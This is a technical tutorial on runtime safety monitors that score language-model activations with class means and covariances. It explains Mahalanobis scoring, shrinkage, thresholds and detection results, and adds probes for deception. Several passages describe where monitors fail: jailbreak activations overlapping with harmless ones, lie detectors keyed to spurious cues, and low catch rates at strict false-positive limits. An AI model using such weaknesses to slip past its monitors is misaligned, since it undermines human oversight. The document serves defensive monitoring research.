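# Using class-conditional activation statistics as a runtime safety monitor

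## Internal states, monitors and how they are scored

A class-conditional activation monitor is a safety check that runs alongside a language model. It compares some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, with activations recorded earlier from two labelled sets of examples, one safe and one harmful (or one honest and one deceptive). If the new activations fit the harmful set well enough, the monitor raises an alarm. An operator can then halt the reply, or pass it to a reviewer, before the user has read all of it.

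Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, an example from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026). As the model processes the request, the monitor copies a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, from one fixed point inside the model. The monitor already stores the mean and a measure of the spread of the vectors that harmless requests produced at that point, and the same for harmful requests. It measures the new vector's distance from each mean, allowing for the spread, and takes the difference. If the vector is closer to the harmful mean by more than a preset margin, the monitor raises an alarm. Otherwise, the model carries on and the user notices nothing.

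*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a working version. It estimates the two summaries from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, reads the model's activations at eight depths instead of one, and raises an alarm only if the score stays high for three steps in a row. The alarm pauses the reply while a language model checks whether the text is harmful. This second check is included because a vector can lie close to the harmful examples even when the text is harmless.

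### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B, a much-studied open model, has 32. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the state at a given layer as the token's starting vector plus the output of every block up to and including that layer.

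An activation is that vector, for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 coordinates. A twenty-token request produces 640 activations across the model's 32 layers, so a monitor's builder must choose which to read. Many builders use the last token, because attention at that position can draw on the whole request. They usually choose the layer by trying different ones. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, took 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, found the line at each layer that best separates the two groups when activations are projected onto it, and kept the layer that did best on another 100 prompts.

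These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. The dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) explains that a model can represent more concepts than its activations have coordinates by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each concept then only slightly affects the measurement of another.

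The hypothesis does well for harmful requests. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a direction in each of twelve small models using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. These directions also separated harmful from harmless prompts in collections not used for fitting. However, the direction found by reading the last token was about 73 degrees from the one found in the same layer by taking the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. Both detected harm well, so it is safer not to assume that a model has a single harm direction.

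### Four kinds of monitor

A monitor built on class-conditional statistics reads activations and needs labelled examples of both classes. For each class it stores a mean and usually a covariance, a matrix recording how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A monitor can also use these statistics to detect unfamiliar inputs. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model with a safe mean, an unsafe mean and one covariance for both classes. The model measures an input's distance to each mean and flags the input if even the smaller distance is large. A flag means that the input resembles nothing in the training data, not that it resembles the harmful examples.

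A linear probe also reads activations and needs examples with both labels, but it stores much less, only one weight per coordinate and a cut-off for the weighted sum. The probe measures position along a single line, so an activation far from both classes can still get an ordinary score.

One-class detectors also use activations, but they learn only from normal examples and flag whatever lies far from them. Chen and colleagues argue for this design because new attacks and new categories of harm keep appearing, and no labelled set contains them in advance. The drawback is that a one-class detector may well flag a request that is unusual but harmless, such as one written in a rare dialect.

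A text classifier ignores activations and judges the prompt, the response or both as text. Building one requires either labelled text or a general-purpose language model given written instructions instead of training examples. It works even when the operator cannot access the monitored model's internals, but it usually costs more to run because a second model has to read everything. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report in *Telling FIBS* that the strong text monitors they tested cost orders of magnitude more than their activation probes. To limit this cost, Liu and colleagues run an activation monitor on everything and use the text classifier only when that monitor flags something suspicious.

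### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Each of these monitors can produce a single number, and the operator chooses a threshold above which that number raises an alarm. Suppose somebody tests a monitor on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests at two thresholds, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Harmful, alarm | Harmful, no alarm | Harmless, alarm | Harmless, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
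| High | 80 | 20 | 10 | 990 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 100 | 900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 80% at the high threshold and 95% at the low one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 1% at the high threshold and 10% at the low one. Lowering the threshold catches 15 more harmful requests but causes 90 more false alarms.

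To judge a monitor without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the score ranks the cases backwards, so reversing it would rank them almost perfectly. On Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues measured 0.972 for a linear probe with labels for both classes and 0.937 for their best one-class detector, so the harmful labels added only 0.035.

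AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so a high score can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests AI agents on office-style tasks under pressure and includes a probe for false reports, which reads activations from a second model as it replays the agent's transcript. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for a 1% FPR, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all of them at 5%, so it would be a poor detector only for an operator who could not tolerate an FPR above 1%. Llorente-Saguer found a similar gap in a nine-billion-parameter text classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.94 but a TPR of 30% at 1% FPR.

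The unit of counting also affects the rates. The 1% in *AgentDecept* is a share of harmless turns, while the 7 out of 37 is a share of whole runs, and an agent that takes twenty harmless turns has twenty chances to trigger a false alarm. Thresholds also depend on the data used to set them. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), thresholds for harmful-request probes did not carry over between datasets, and on an independent set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

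### What the label refers to

All these figures are calculated against a given label, so their meaning depends on what that label describes. "Harmful" may describe the request or the reply, and a deception label describes something else.

A harmful prompt does not always get a harmful reply. One model may refuse a harmful request about a neighbour's Wi-Fi while another starts listing steps. Mishra and colleagues put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and collected 41,944 replies. The prompt collections marked 53% of the prompts as malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful, and the prompt and reply labels agreed in 50.46% of cases. That agreement rate probably overstates the mismatch, because two of the four collections use "malicious" for prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions but need not ask for anything dangerous. The differences between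 models are harder to attribute to labelling. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven, so a label on the prompt alone could not predict which models would reply harmfully.

Llorente-Saguer also tested "abliterated" models, whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal mechanism. Harmful requests were about as easy to detect in these models as in the originals, with AUROCs differing by at most 0.003. A monitor fitted to harmful requests may therefore give similar readings whether the model is about to refuse or comply.

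A monitor can also miss jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Liu and colleagues found that the activations jailbreaks produce overlap with harmless ones at the end of the prompt, then drift towards the harmful region as the model replies. They computed their activation statistics from instructions only, because models that refuse supply few harmful replies to learn from. So they fitted the monitor to labels on requests but use it to catch harmful replies. In their tests the full system stopped 95% of attacks on average, but fitting the monitor to requests did not guarantee that result.

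Deception needs its own label. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods, which are roughly statements that the model represents as false. A complete and accurate guide to breaking into a network contains none, while a polite refusal may contain one if the model claims not to know how. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception by its effects, as output that leads somebody to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system, whatever the system intended. A misleading truth can be deception on that definition without being a knowing falsehood, and an innocent error is neither. Even for deception alone, a builder has to choose how to word the honest and dishonest instructions behind a probe. In the experiments of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), that wording explained 70.6% of the variation in the probe's performance, while the choice of training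 facts explained 2.5%.

### What a match can and cannot establish

A monitor can be fitted to any difference that separates the two sets of examples, including unintended ones. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one standard collection all end in a full stop, while most of the harmless prompts in another do not. The full stops alone would have separated the two sets almost perfectly if they had been left in place.

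Lie detectors have a subtler version of the problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracks truth should rate the correct answer as more truthful. On a test set of such pairs, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, which coincided with truth in their training examples.

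*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) traces a probe's failure to its training data, using a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations cannot distinguish them. That probe scored 0.006 when applied to a model trained to deceive rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still encoded the true answer. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so its better labels may not account for all of the improvement.

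Even if the label is sound and the monitor tracks it, an alarm does not show that the detected state caused the behaviour. Researchers test for causation by adding a direction to the activations, which they call steering, and checking whether the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering with detection for truthfulness and sentiment, and found that different directions worked best for each in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that detects made-up entities with an AUROC of 1.000 but barely changes how the model responds to them when used for steering.

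*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two standard ways of fitting a direction. For deception and awareness of high stakes, one method was best at detection and the other was best at steering. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the reverse was true. Ermellino and colleagues report that their safe–unsafe direction does play a causal role. A monitor can be useful even if its signal is only correlated with the behaviour, but anyone who wants to treat its alarm as an explanation of what the model did has to test the direction by intervening on it, for that model and that concept.

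## Estimating the statistics of each class and scoring a new input

The usual way to turn two labelled sets of activations into a monitor is Gaussian discriminant analysis. It treats the activations of each class as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, a cloud of points that is densest at the class mean and thins out faster in some directions than in others. The monitor's score for a new activation is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability densities under the safe and harmful distributions. If both clouds have the same shape, the method is also called linear discriminant analysis, which Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, trace to a 1936 paper by Fisher.

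### The procedure

1. Collect examples labelled safe or harmful, and set some of each aside.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, run the model on every example, and record the activation at that point.
3. Average the activations in each class to get the means μ_safe and μ_harm. Subtract from every activation the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from what remains.
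4. Shrink Σ towards a simpler matrix, so that it has a reliable inverse.
5. For a new activation x, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each mean: d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
6. Form the log-likelihood ratio, ½(d²_safe − d²_harm). It is positive when x fits the harmful class better.
7. Add the prior log-odds, the logarithm of how many harmful requests the operator expects for each safe one.
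8. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold chosen on the examples set aside in step 1.

The Mahalanobis distance generalises counting standard deviations from the mean. In one dimension, a point 6 units from the mean of data with a standard deviation of 3 is at a Mahalanobis distance of 6/3 = 2. In many dimensions, Σ⁻¹ does this scaling in every direction at once, so a difference of a given size adds less to the distance along directions in which activations of the same class vary more.

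The half in step 6 comes from the formula for the normal distribution. Faouzi and Colliot (2023), in *Classic machine learning methods*, write the logarithm of the density as −½d² − ½ log|Σ| plus a constant, where the determinant |Σ| measures the volume of the cloud. With a shared covariance, the determinant term is the same for both classes and cancels in the ratio. A builder who estimates a separate covariance for each class has to keep the term, because a wide cloud spreads the same total probability over more space, so it is less dense at its centre. Liu and colleagues use separate covariances for benign and malicious activations, after reducing the activations to the few directions in which they vary most.

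### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The safe mean is (0, 0) and the harmful mean is (2, 1). In both classes, the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations 2 and 0.5, so Σ = diag(4, 0.25). A new request produces the activation (2, 0).

Measured with a ruler, the new point is 2 units from the safe mean and 1 unit from the harmful mean, so Euclidean distance says harmful. But the 2 units separating it from the safe mean lie along the first coordinate, where they amount to one standard deviation. The 1 unit separating it from the harmful mean lies along the second coordinate, where it amounts to two. The squared Mahalanobis distances are

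d²_safe = 2²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1

d²_harm = 0²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 4

and the log-likelihood ratio is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5. The activation is about 4.5 times as probable under the safe class as under the harmful one, and the verdict is safe.

If safe and harmful requests were equally common, the prior log-odds would be zero and the probability of harm would be 18%. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, the prior log-odds would be −4.6 and the probability would fall to about 0.2%.

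### Too few examples for the covariance

The covariance is harder to estimate than the means. With p coordinates it has p(p + 1)/2 free entries, or 8,390,656 for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B. After the two class means are subtracted, the activations from 1,000 examples can vary in at most 998 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,098 others. The covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined because step 5 would have to divide by zero.

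Having more examples than coordinates removes the zeros, but the estimated variances are still biased. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, show that when a covariance is estimated from a sample, its largest variances are too large and its smallest too small. The Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so it gives the most weight to the directions whose variance is most underestimated. A small chance difference between the class means along such a direction can then dominate the score.

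Their remedy is to average the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − γ) Σ̂ + γ m I

Here Σ̂ is the estimated covariance, m is the average variance across coordinates and I is the identity matrix, so m I describes a round cloud of points. The weight γ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the builder uses the sample covariance unchanged. At 1 every direction has the same variance, so the Mahalanobis distance ranks points as Euclidean distance does. Ledoit and Wolf derive the γ that brings the shrunk matrix closest on average to the true covariance. This γ is large when the sample covariance is noisy, and a builder can estimate it from the activations alone.

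The amount of shrinkage can change how an input is classified. In the two-dimensional example, the average variance is 2.125. With γ = 0.5, the variances become about 3.06 and 1.19, the log-likelihood ratio rises from −1.5 to +0.23, and the point (2, 0) switches from safe to harmful. The switch happens at γ = 0.32. The example assumes the original covariance is correct, so shrinkage can only make the estimate worse. With 1,000 real activations, the covariance has no usable inverse without shrinkage, so some of this error is unavoidable.

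Builders choose the strength of shrinkage in different ways. The Ledoit–Wolf formula aims at an accurate covariance, and Shen and Dong point out that this is a different goal from accurate classification. Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues (2026), in *LE-GDA*, who classify images with the same kind of model, try several strengths and keep the one that classifies a labelled validation set best. Another image-classification paper, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation*, avoids the search by using a fixed formula from the statisticians Kubokawa and Srivastava. With n examples, it estimates the inverse covariance as

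p [(n − 1) Σ̂ + tr(Σ̂) I]⁻¹

where tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Maniamfu and colleagues rewrite this as ordinary shrinkage followed by a rescaling. In terms of γ, the weight on the round cloud works out at p/(p + n − 1). For 4,096 coordinates that is 98% with 100 examples, 80% with 1,000 and 29% with 10,000. The formula therefore relies on the estimated covariance only as far as the number of examples justifies. At 98%, only directions with many times the average variance still get noticeably less weight than the rest.

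When the classes share a covariance matrix, steps 5 and 6 reduce to a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, as in a linear probe. The running monitor therefore does not need the matrix, which is large, and Maniamfu and colleagues discard it once they have computed the weights.

### Setting the threshold

It is more reliable to set the threshold from the scores of harmless examples not used in the fitting than to set it at zero. With 1,000 such examples and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth-highest and eleventh-highest scores. Zero would be the natural choice if activations were exactly normal, the estimated covariance were exact and the operator knew the true share of harmful requests, but none of these is safe to assume. The rescaling in the Kubokawa–Srivastava formula also scales every score by a common factor, which preserves their order but means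 that a score of −1.5 no longer has its textbook meaning. When the threshold is set from harmless examples, step 7 doesn't affect the alarms, because the prior adds the same amount to every score and the threshold shifts by that amount too. An operator needs the prior only to read the score as a probability.

Keeping these examples separate matters more here than in most statistics, because with thousands of coordinates and fewer examples, a fitted monitor can separate its own training examples far better than new ones. The rule is also easy to break by accident. Maniamfu and colleagues found that, for one large image collection, the code that Wang and colleagues released chose a setting using the same 50,000 images it then used to measure accuracy. For the other ten collections in the comparison, the code used separate images for the two steps.

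### From image classifiers to language models

The direct predecessor of today's monitors is a detector for image classifiers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed a mean for each class and one covariance for all classes, then flagged any image far from the nearest mean. They did this at several layers and used logistic regression to weight the layers' distances. Sharing the covariance had a theoretical justification, since Gaussian discriminant analysis then yields class probabilities of the same mathematical form as the final layer of an ordinary classifier.

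Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called that assumption implausible. In such classifiers, each class's activations tend to stretch out from the origin in a different direction, so their distributions have different shapes. They also found that the method's success at detecting unfamiliar images came mostly from directions of low variance, which were nearly useless for telling the known classes apart. The 2018 results are therefore weak evidence that comparing distances to a safe and a harmful mean will work, and stronger evidence has to come from language models.

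### The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, which checks whether a request is harmful before the model starts to reply. It uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, taken from the output of each layer's feed-forward block. For each layer, it fits a safe mean, a harmful mean and a shared covariance, and computes the inverse covariance with the Kubokawa–Srivastava formula. This gives one Gaussian classifier per layer, which outputs a probability that the prompt is harmful.

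The Moderator then adds up these probabilities, with a learned weight for each layer, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Fitting penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero, so the finished monitor uses only some of the layers. In tests, a small subset of layers did better than either a single layer or all of them. The layers that mattered were the middle ones in Mistral and the last ones in OLMo2.

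Turning each layer's score into a probability before adding addresses a problem that Maniamfu and colleagues found in image models. The raw scores from different layers could differ in spread by a factor of more than a thousand, so the layer with the largest numbers would have decided the outcome of a plain average. They solved this by standardising each input's scores across all the classes, but that would not suit a safety monitor. With only two classes, standardising turns every pair of scores into +1 and −1 and discards how far apart they were.

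The printed formula for the layer probabilities contains a slip. Chrabąszcz and colleagues give the probability of class c as exp(d_c) divided by the sum of exp(d) over both classes, so the class whose mean is farther away gets the higher probability. The standard form, with equal priors, uses minus half the squared distance:

P(c | x) = exp(−½ d_c²) / Σ_k exp(−½ d_k²)

In the two-dimensional example, where the distances are 1 and 2, the printed formula gives a 73% probability of harm and the standard one gives 18%. The error probably does not affect the results. The layer weights can be negative, so the fitting could have compensated for a reversed sign, apart from a constant shift in the total. The quantities that Chrabąszcz and colleagues say the monitor stores, chiefly Σ⁻¹μ for each class, also belong to the standard formula. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the standard formula.

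The monitor needs very little memory and compute. For Llama-3.1-8B, it stores about 24 kilobytes per layer, or 768 kilobytes if it used all 32 layers. A typical guard model, which is a text classifier built to screen prompts, takes up roughly 16 gigabytes. The monitored model already computes the activations to answer the prompt, and scoring them adds less than 0.001% to the compute needed to process it.

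### Detection results

Chrabąszcz and colleagues fitted the Moderator to the training part of WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and tested it on eight datasets of harmful prompts. They report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful prompts that raise an alarm, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over the eight datasets, the Moderator scored 90.18 on OLMo2 7B, 88.30 on Llama 8B, 87.55 on Mistral 7B and 85.95 on Qwen3 8B. Among the dedicated guard models, WildGuard scored highest at 88.93, and LlamaGuard3 scored 79.56. The Moderator takes up a few hundred kilobytes but performed about as well as WildGuard, slightly better or slightly worse depending on which model's activations it read.

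A detector that flagged every prompt would average 70.8 across the eight datasets, based on their sizes. Two of the datasets contain no harmless prompts, so it would score 100 on both. In a third, WildJailbreak, 2,000 of the 2,210 prompts are harmful, so it would score 95.0, while the Moderator on Llama scored 94.7. The average scores therefore cover a narrower range than they appear to, and LlamaGuard3's 79.56 is less than nine points above this baseline.

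The comparison with LlamaGuard3 also depends on how each dataset defines harm. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions put to a chatbot, the Moderator on Llama scored 69.2 and LlamaGuard3 scored 54.1. On an OpenAI dataset with its own risk categories, LlamaGuard3 scored higher, with 79.1 to the Moderator's 72.9. The Moderator had the advantage of training examples from the same source as one of the eight tests. The team that built that source also made WildGuard, so the near-tie with WildGuard is better evidence about the method than the wide lead over LlamaGuard3.

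The Moderator's lead over earlier activation-based monitors is harder to determine, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues report two different sets of scores for the two earlier methods they compare it with. On OLMo2, the Moderator beat the better of the two by either 2.8 or 0.8 points.

To find out what produced the Moderator's results, they replaced the Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance, and the selection of layers with the last layer alone:

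| Distance | Layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Last | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Euclidean | Several | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

Most of the gain comes from the covariance. On Llama, accounting for the spread of the activations raised the average from 77.17 to 86.25, and reading several layers raised it only about two more points, to 88.30. On Qwen3, the extra layers added just 0.6 points. A builder short of time could fit a single layer with the covariance and lose little performance.

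Using the last token's activations scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher than averaging activations over all tokens, on every model. With the last layer alone, Gaussian discriminant analysis scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, on three of the models and 0.1 points lower on Mistral.

### How much data, and from where

With 1,000 training examples instead of the full set, the Moderator's average score fell by 1.9 points on Llama, to 86.18, and by 3.1 on OLMo2, to 87.07. With only 100 examples, it still reached 82.68 on Llama. With so few examples, the covariance formula puts 98% of its weight on the round cloud, which has equal spread in every direction, and the score is close to the 83.73 that Euclidean distance achieved with several layers and all the data. When examples are scarce, most of the performance seems to come from the class means,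 and the covariance starts to improve the score noticeably somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples.

The source of the examples can matter more than their number. Chrabąszcz and colleagues refitted the Moderator on each of three datasets separately and on all three together. The table below shows the F1 scores on Llama, and its last column gives the average score on the five datasets that supplied no training examples.

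| Fitted on | Aegis | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.1 | 62.5 | 76.4 | 85.4 |
| ToxicChat | 71.0 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 85.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 85.1 | 69.2 | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| All three | 87.9 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 90.9 |

A monitor fitted on Aegis scored 21 points lower on ToxicChat than one fitted on ToxicChat itself, and a monitor fitted on ToxicChat scored 19 points lower on Aegis than one fitted on Aegis. Part of the gap is probably disagreement about what counts as harmful, since Aegis is annotated with thirteen categories of risk and ToxicChat is annotated for toxicity, and no monitor can match two conflicting sets of labels. An operator who fits a monitor on somebody else's examples should expect to lose accuracy. Adding the other two datasets to WildGuardMix improved the score on ToxicChat but slightly lowered the average on the five datasets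 not used for training.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that the Moderator generalises better than the two earlier activation-based methods, and it did in most of their comparisons. In one exception, with OLMo2 and training examples from Aegis, one of the earlier methods averaged 85.8 on the five other datasets, while the Moderator averaged 83.4.

The monitor's performance also depends on the model it monitors. On Llama 8B without instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests and usually to refuse some of them), its average F1 was 78.34, ten points lower than on the tuned version. It did a little better on larger models, reaching 90.50 on Llama 70B. For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, waiting until the end of that chain added at most half a point, and it made the monitor worse on the smallest models.

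### What happens after an alarm

To measure how many harmful replies the monitor prevents, Chrabąszcz and colleagues had the system return a fixed refusal whenever the Moderator raised an alarm, and used WildGuard to judge the replies to the WildGuardMix test prompts. A detection score does not measure this, because the model would have refused some of the flagged requests anyway.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered harmfully: model alone | With Moderator | Harmless prompts refused: model alone | With Moderator |
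|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 36.2% | 15.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 15.9% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| OLMo2 7B | 20.8% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.5% | 18.3% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The monitor helps more when the model alone refuses fewer harmful prompts. With the monitor, the share of harmful prompts Mistral answered fell from nearly four in five to about one in six, but it also refused four more of every hundred harmless prompts. OLMo2 already refused most harmful prompts, and its refusal rate on them rose by only six percentage points. In all four cases, between 15% and 18% of harmful prompts were still answered. Lowering the threshold would reduce that share but would also cause more harmless requests to be refused.

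Refusing outright also worked better than using the alarm to trigger a gentler intervention, such as steering. Steering on every prompt made Llama refuse 54% of harmless requests. Steering only after an alarm reduced that to 4.7%, but Llama then gave harmful replies to 44.6% of harmful prompts, more than with no intervention. Adding a written safety instruction to flagged prompts did better, with 26.9% harmful replies and 4.0% refusals of harmless prompts, though a fixed refusal still prevented more harm.

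### Where the Moderator fails

The Moderator misses some kinds of harm more often than others. Chrabąszcz and colleagues counted the WildGuardMix prompts that it misclassified on all four models. These made up 24% of the prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, 19% of those with sexual content and 17% of those about fraud and other illegal activities, but none of those about cyberattacks, violence or hate speech. Human annotators might well disagree about whether some of the missed prompts are harmful, such as one that asks for a guide to talking with a fifteen-year-old about sex and consent in coded phrases. Errors shared by all four models are more likely to come from the labels or the training examples than from a badly estimated covariance in one model, so better shrinkage would probably not remove them.

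False alarms on everyday requests were rare for most models. On the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, the Moderator flagged an average of 0.8% of prompts across seven harmless datasets, which included school mathematics, programming tasks and exam questions. It did much worse on a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model, where it flagged 51% of the exam questions despite a respectable average F1 of 85.15 on the harmful datasets. An operator could not have seen this problem from the F1 score, so anyone applying the method to a new model has to test it on many ordinary, harmless requests before trusting the threshold.

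## When the method reduces to a linear probe and when it does not

A monitor that uses one covariance for both classes is a linear probe. It subtracts one squared Mahalanobis distance from the other, and the quadratic terms cancel because they are the same in both. The boundary can curve only if each class has its own covariance, and the curve seems to help little in detecting harmful requests.

### Why the quadratic terms cancel

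Multiplying out the squared distance from an activation x to the mean of class c gives

d²_c = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term does not contain the class mean. With a shared Σ it has the same value for both classes, so it drops out of the log-likelihood ratio ½(d²_safe − d²_harm), which leaves

score(x) = wᵀx + b

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe)

b = ½(μ_safeᵀΣ⁻¹μ_safe − μ_harmᵀΣ⁻¹μ_harm)

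In the two-dimensional example, the means were (0, 0) and (2, 1) and the variances were 4 and 0.25. The weights are therefore (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), and b is −2.5. The point (2, 0) scores 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 − 2.5 = −1.5, the same value as computed from the two distances. The means differ twice as much on the first coordinate as on the second, but the second gets eight times the weight because its variance is one-sixteenth as large.

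Each single-layer classifier in the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator is a linear probe in this sense. The full Moderator is not quite linear, because it converts each layer's score into a probability and then adds the probabilities.

### Three ways to choose the weights

The simplest linear probe is the difference in means, which uses μ_harm − μ_safe as its weights and ignores the covariance. In the example, its weights are (2, 1). With the boundary halfway between the means, it gives the point (2, 0) a score of +1.5 and classifies it as harmful, whereas the covariance-adjusted weights give −1.5. If the two classes were normal with these variances, the covariance-adjusted weights would have an AUROC of 0.94 and the difference in means would have 0.81.

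Varying the shrinkage γ from 0 to 1 moves between these two probes. At γ = 0 the weights use the full covariance, and at γ = 1 they point along the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker tested this range in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, for truthfulness and for sentiment. In all six cases detection was best at an intermediate value, usually near γ = 0.5, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples. At γ = 1, the AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. For sentiment on Llama, fitted on 1,000 reviews, the best γ was about 0.76. The Kubokawa–Srivastava formula gives 0.80 for that many reviews and coordinates, so it would have come close to the best setting without a search.

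The covariance may matter less for some concepts than for others. Llorente-Saguer reports that a single mean-difference procedure found nearly optimal harm directions in all twelve of the small models. One possible reason is that the harm direction was, on average, 81.7 degrees from the direction in which benign activations vary most, so that variation added little noise to the score. The angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space of a thousand or more dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. Fitting both versions and comparing them on held-out prompts takes minutes and is worth doing before dropping the covariance.

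Logistic regression assumes only that the log-odds of harm are a weighted sum of the coordinates, and it picks the weights that make the training labels most probable. If both classes are normal with the same covariance, that assumption is true, and with unlimited data logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe). In this case, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC.

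With fewer examples than coordinates, the two methods can overfit in different ways. As its penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary. Gaussian discriminant analysis without shrinkage tends towards the part of the mean difference along which training examples of the same class do not vary, so all safe training examples get one score and all harmful ones get another. Both fits separate the training data perfectly but may do poorly on new data. The penalty in logistic regression therefore serves the same purpose as shrinkage in discriminant analysis.

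Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that Gaussian discriminant analysis slightly outperformed logistic regression on most of their models. The two methods are different estimators of the same kind of score, and a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

The Gaussian method is also more sensitive than logistic regression to violations of its assumptions. Suppose every harmless example lies near 0 on one coordinate, four-fifths of the harmful examples lie near 2, and the remaining fifth, the blatant cases, lie near 20. The harmful mean is then 5.6 and the halfway point is 2.8, so the Gaussian monitor fails to flag four-fifths of the harmful examples. Logistic regression would put its boundary between 0 and 2. Setting the threshold from harmless examples fixes this case. With many coordinates, however, extreme examples also change the direction of the weight vector, which no choice of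 threshold can correct.

### When the classes differ in spread

If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio becomes

score(x) = ½ xᵀ(Σ_safe⁻¹ − Σ_harm⁻¹)x + (Σ_harm⁻¹μ_harm − Σ_safe⁻¹μ_safe)ᵀx + c

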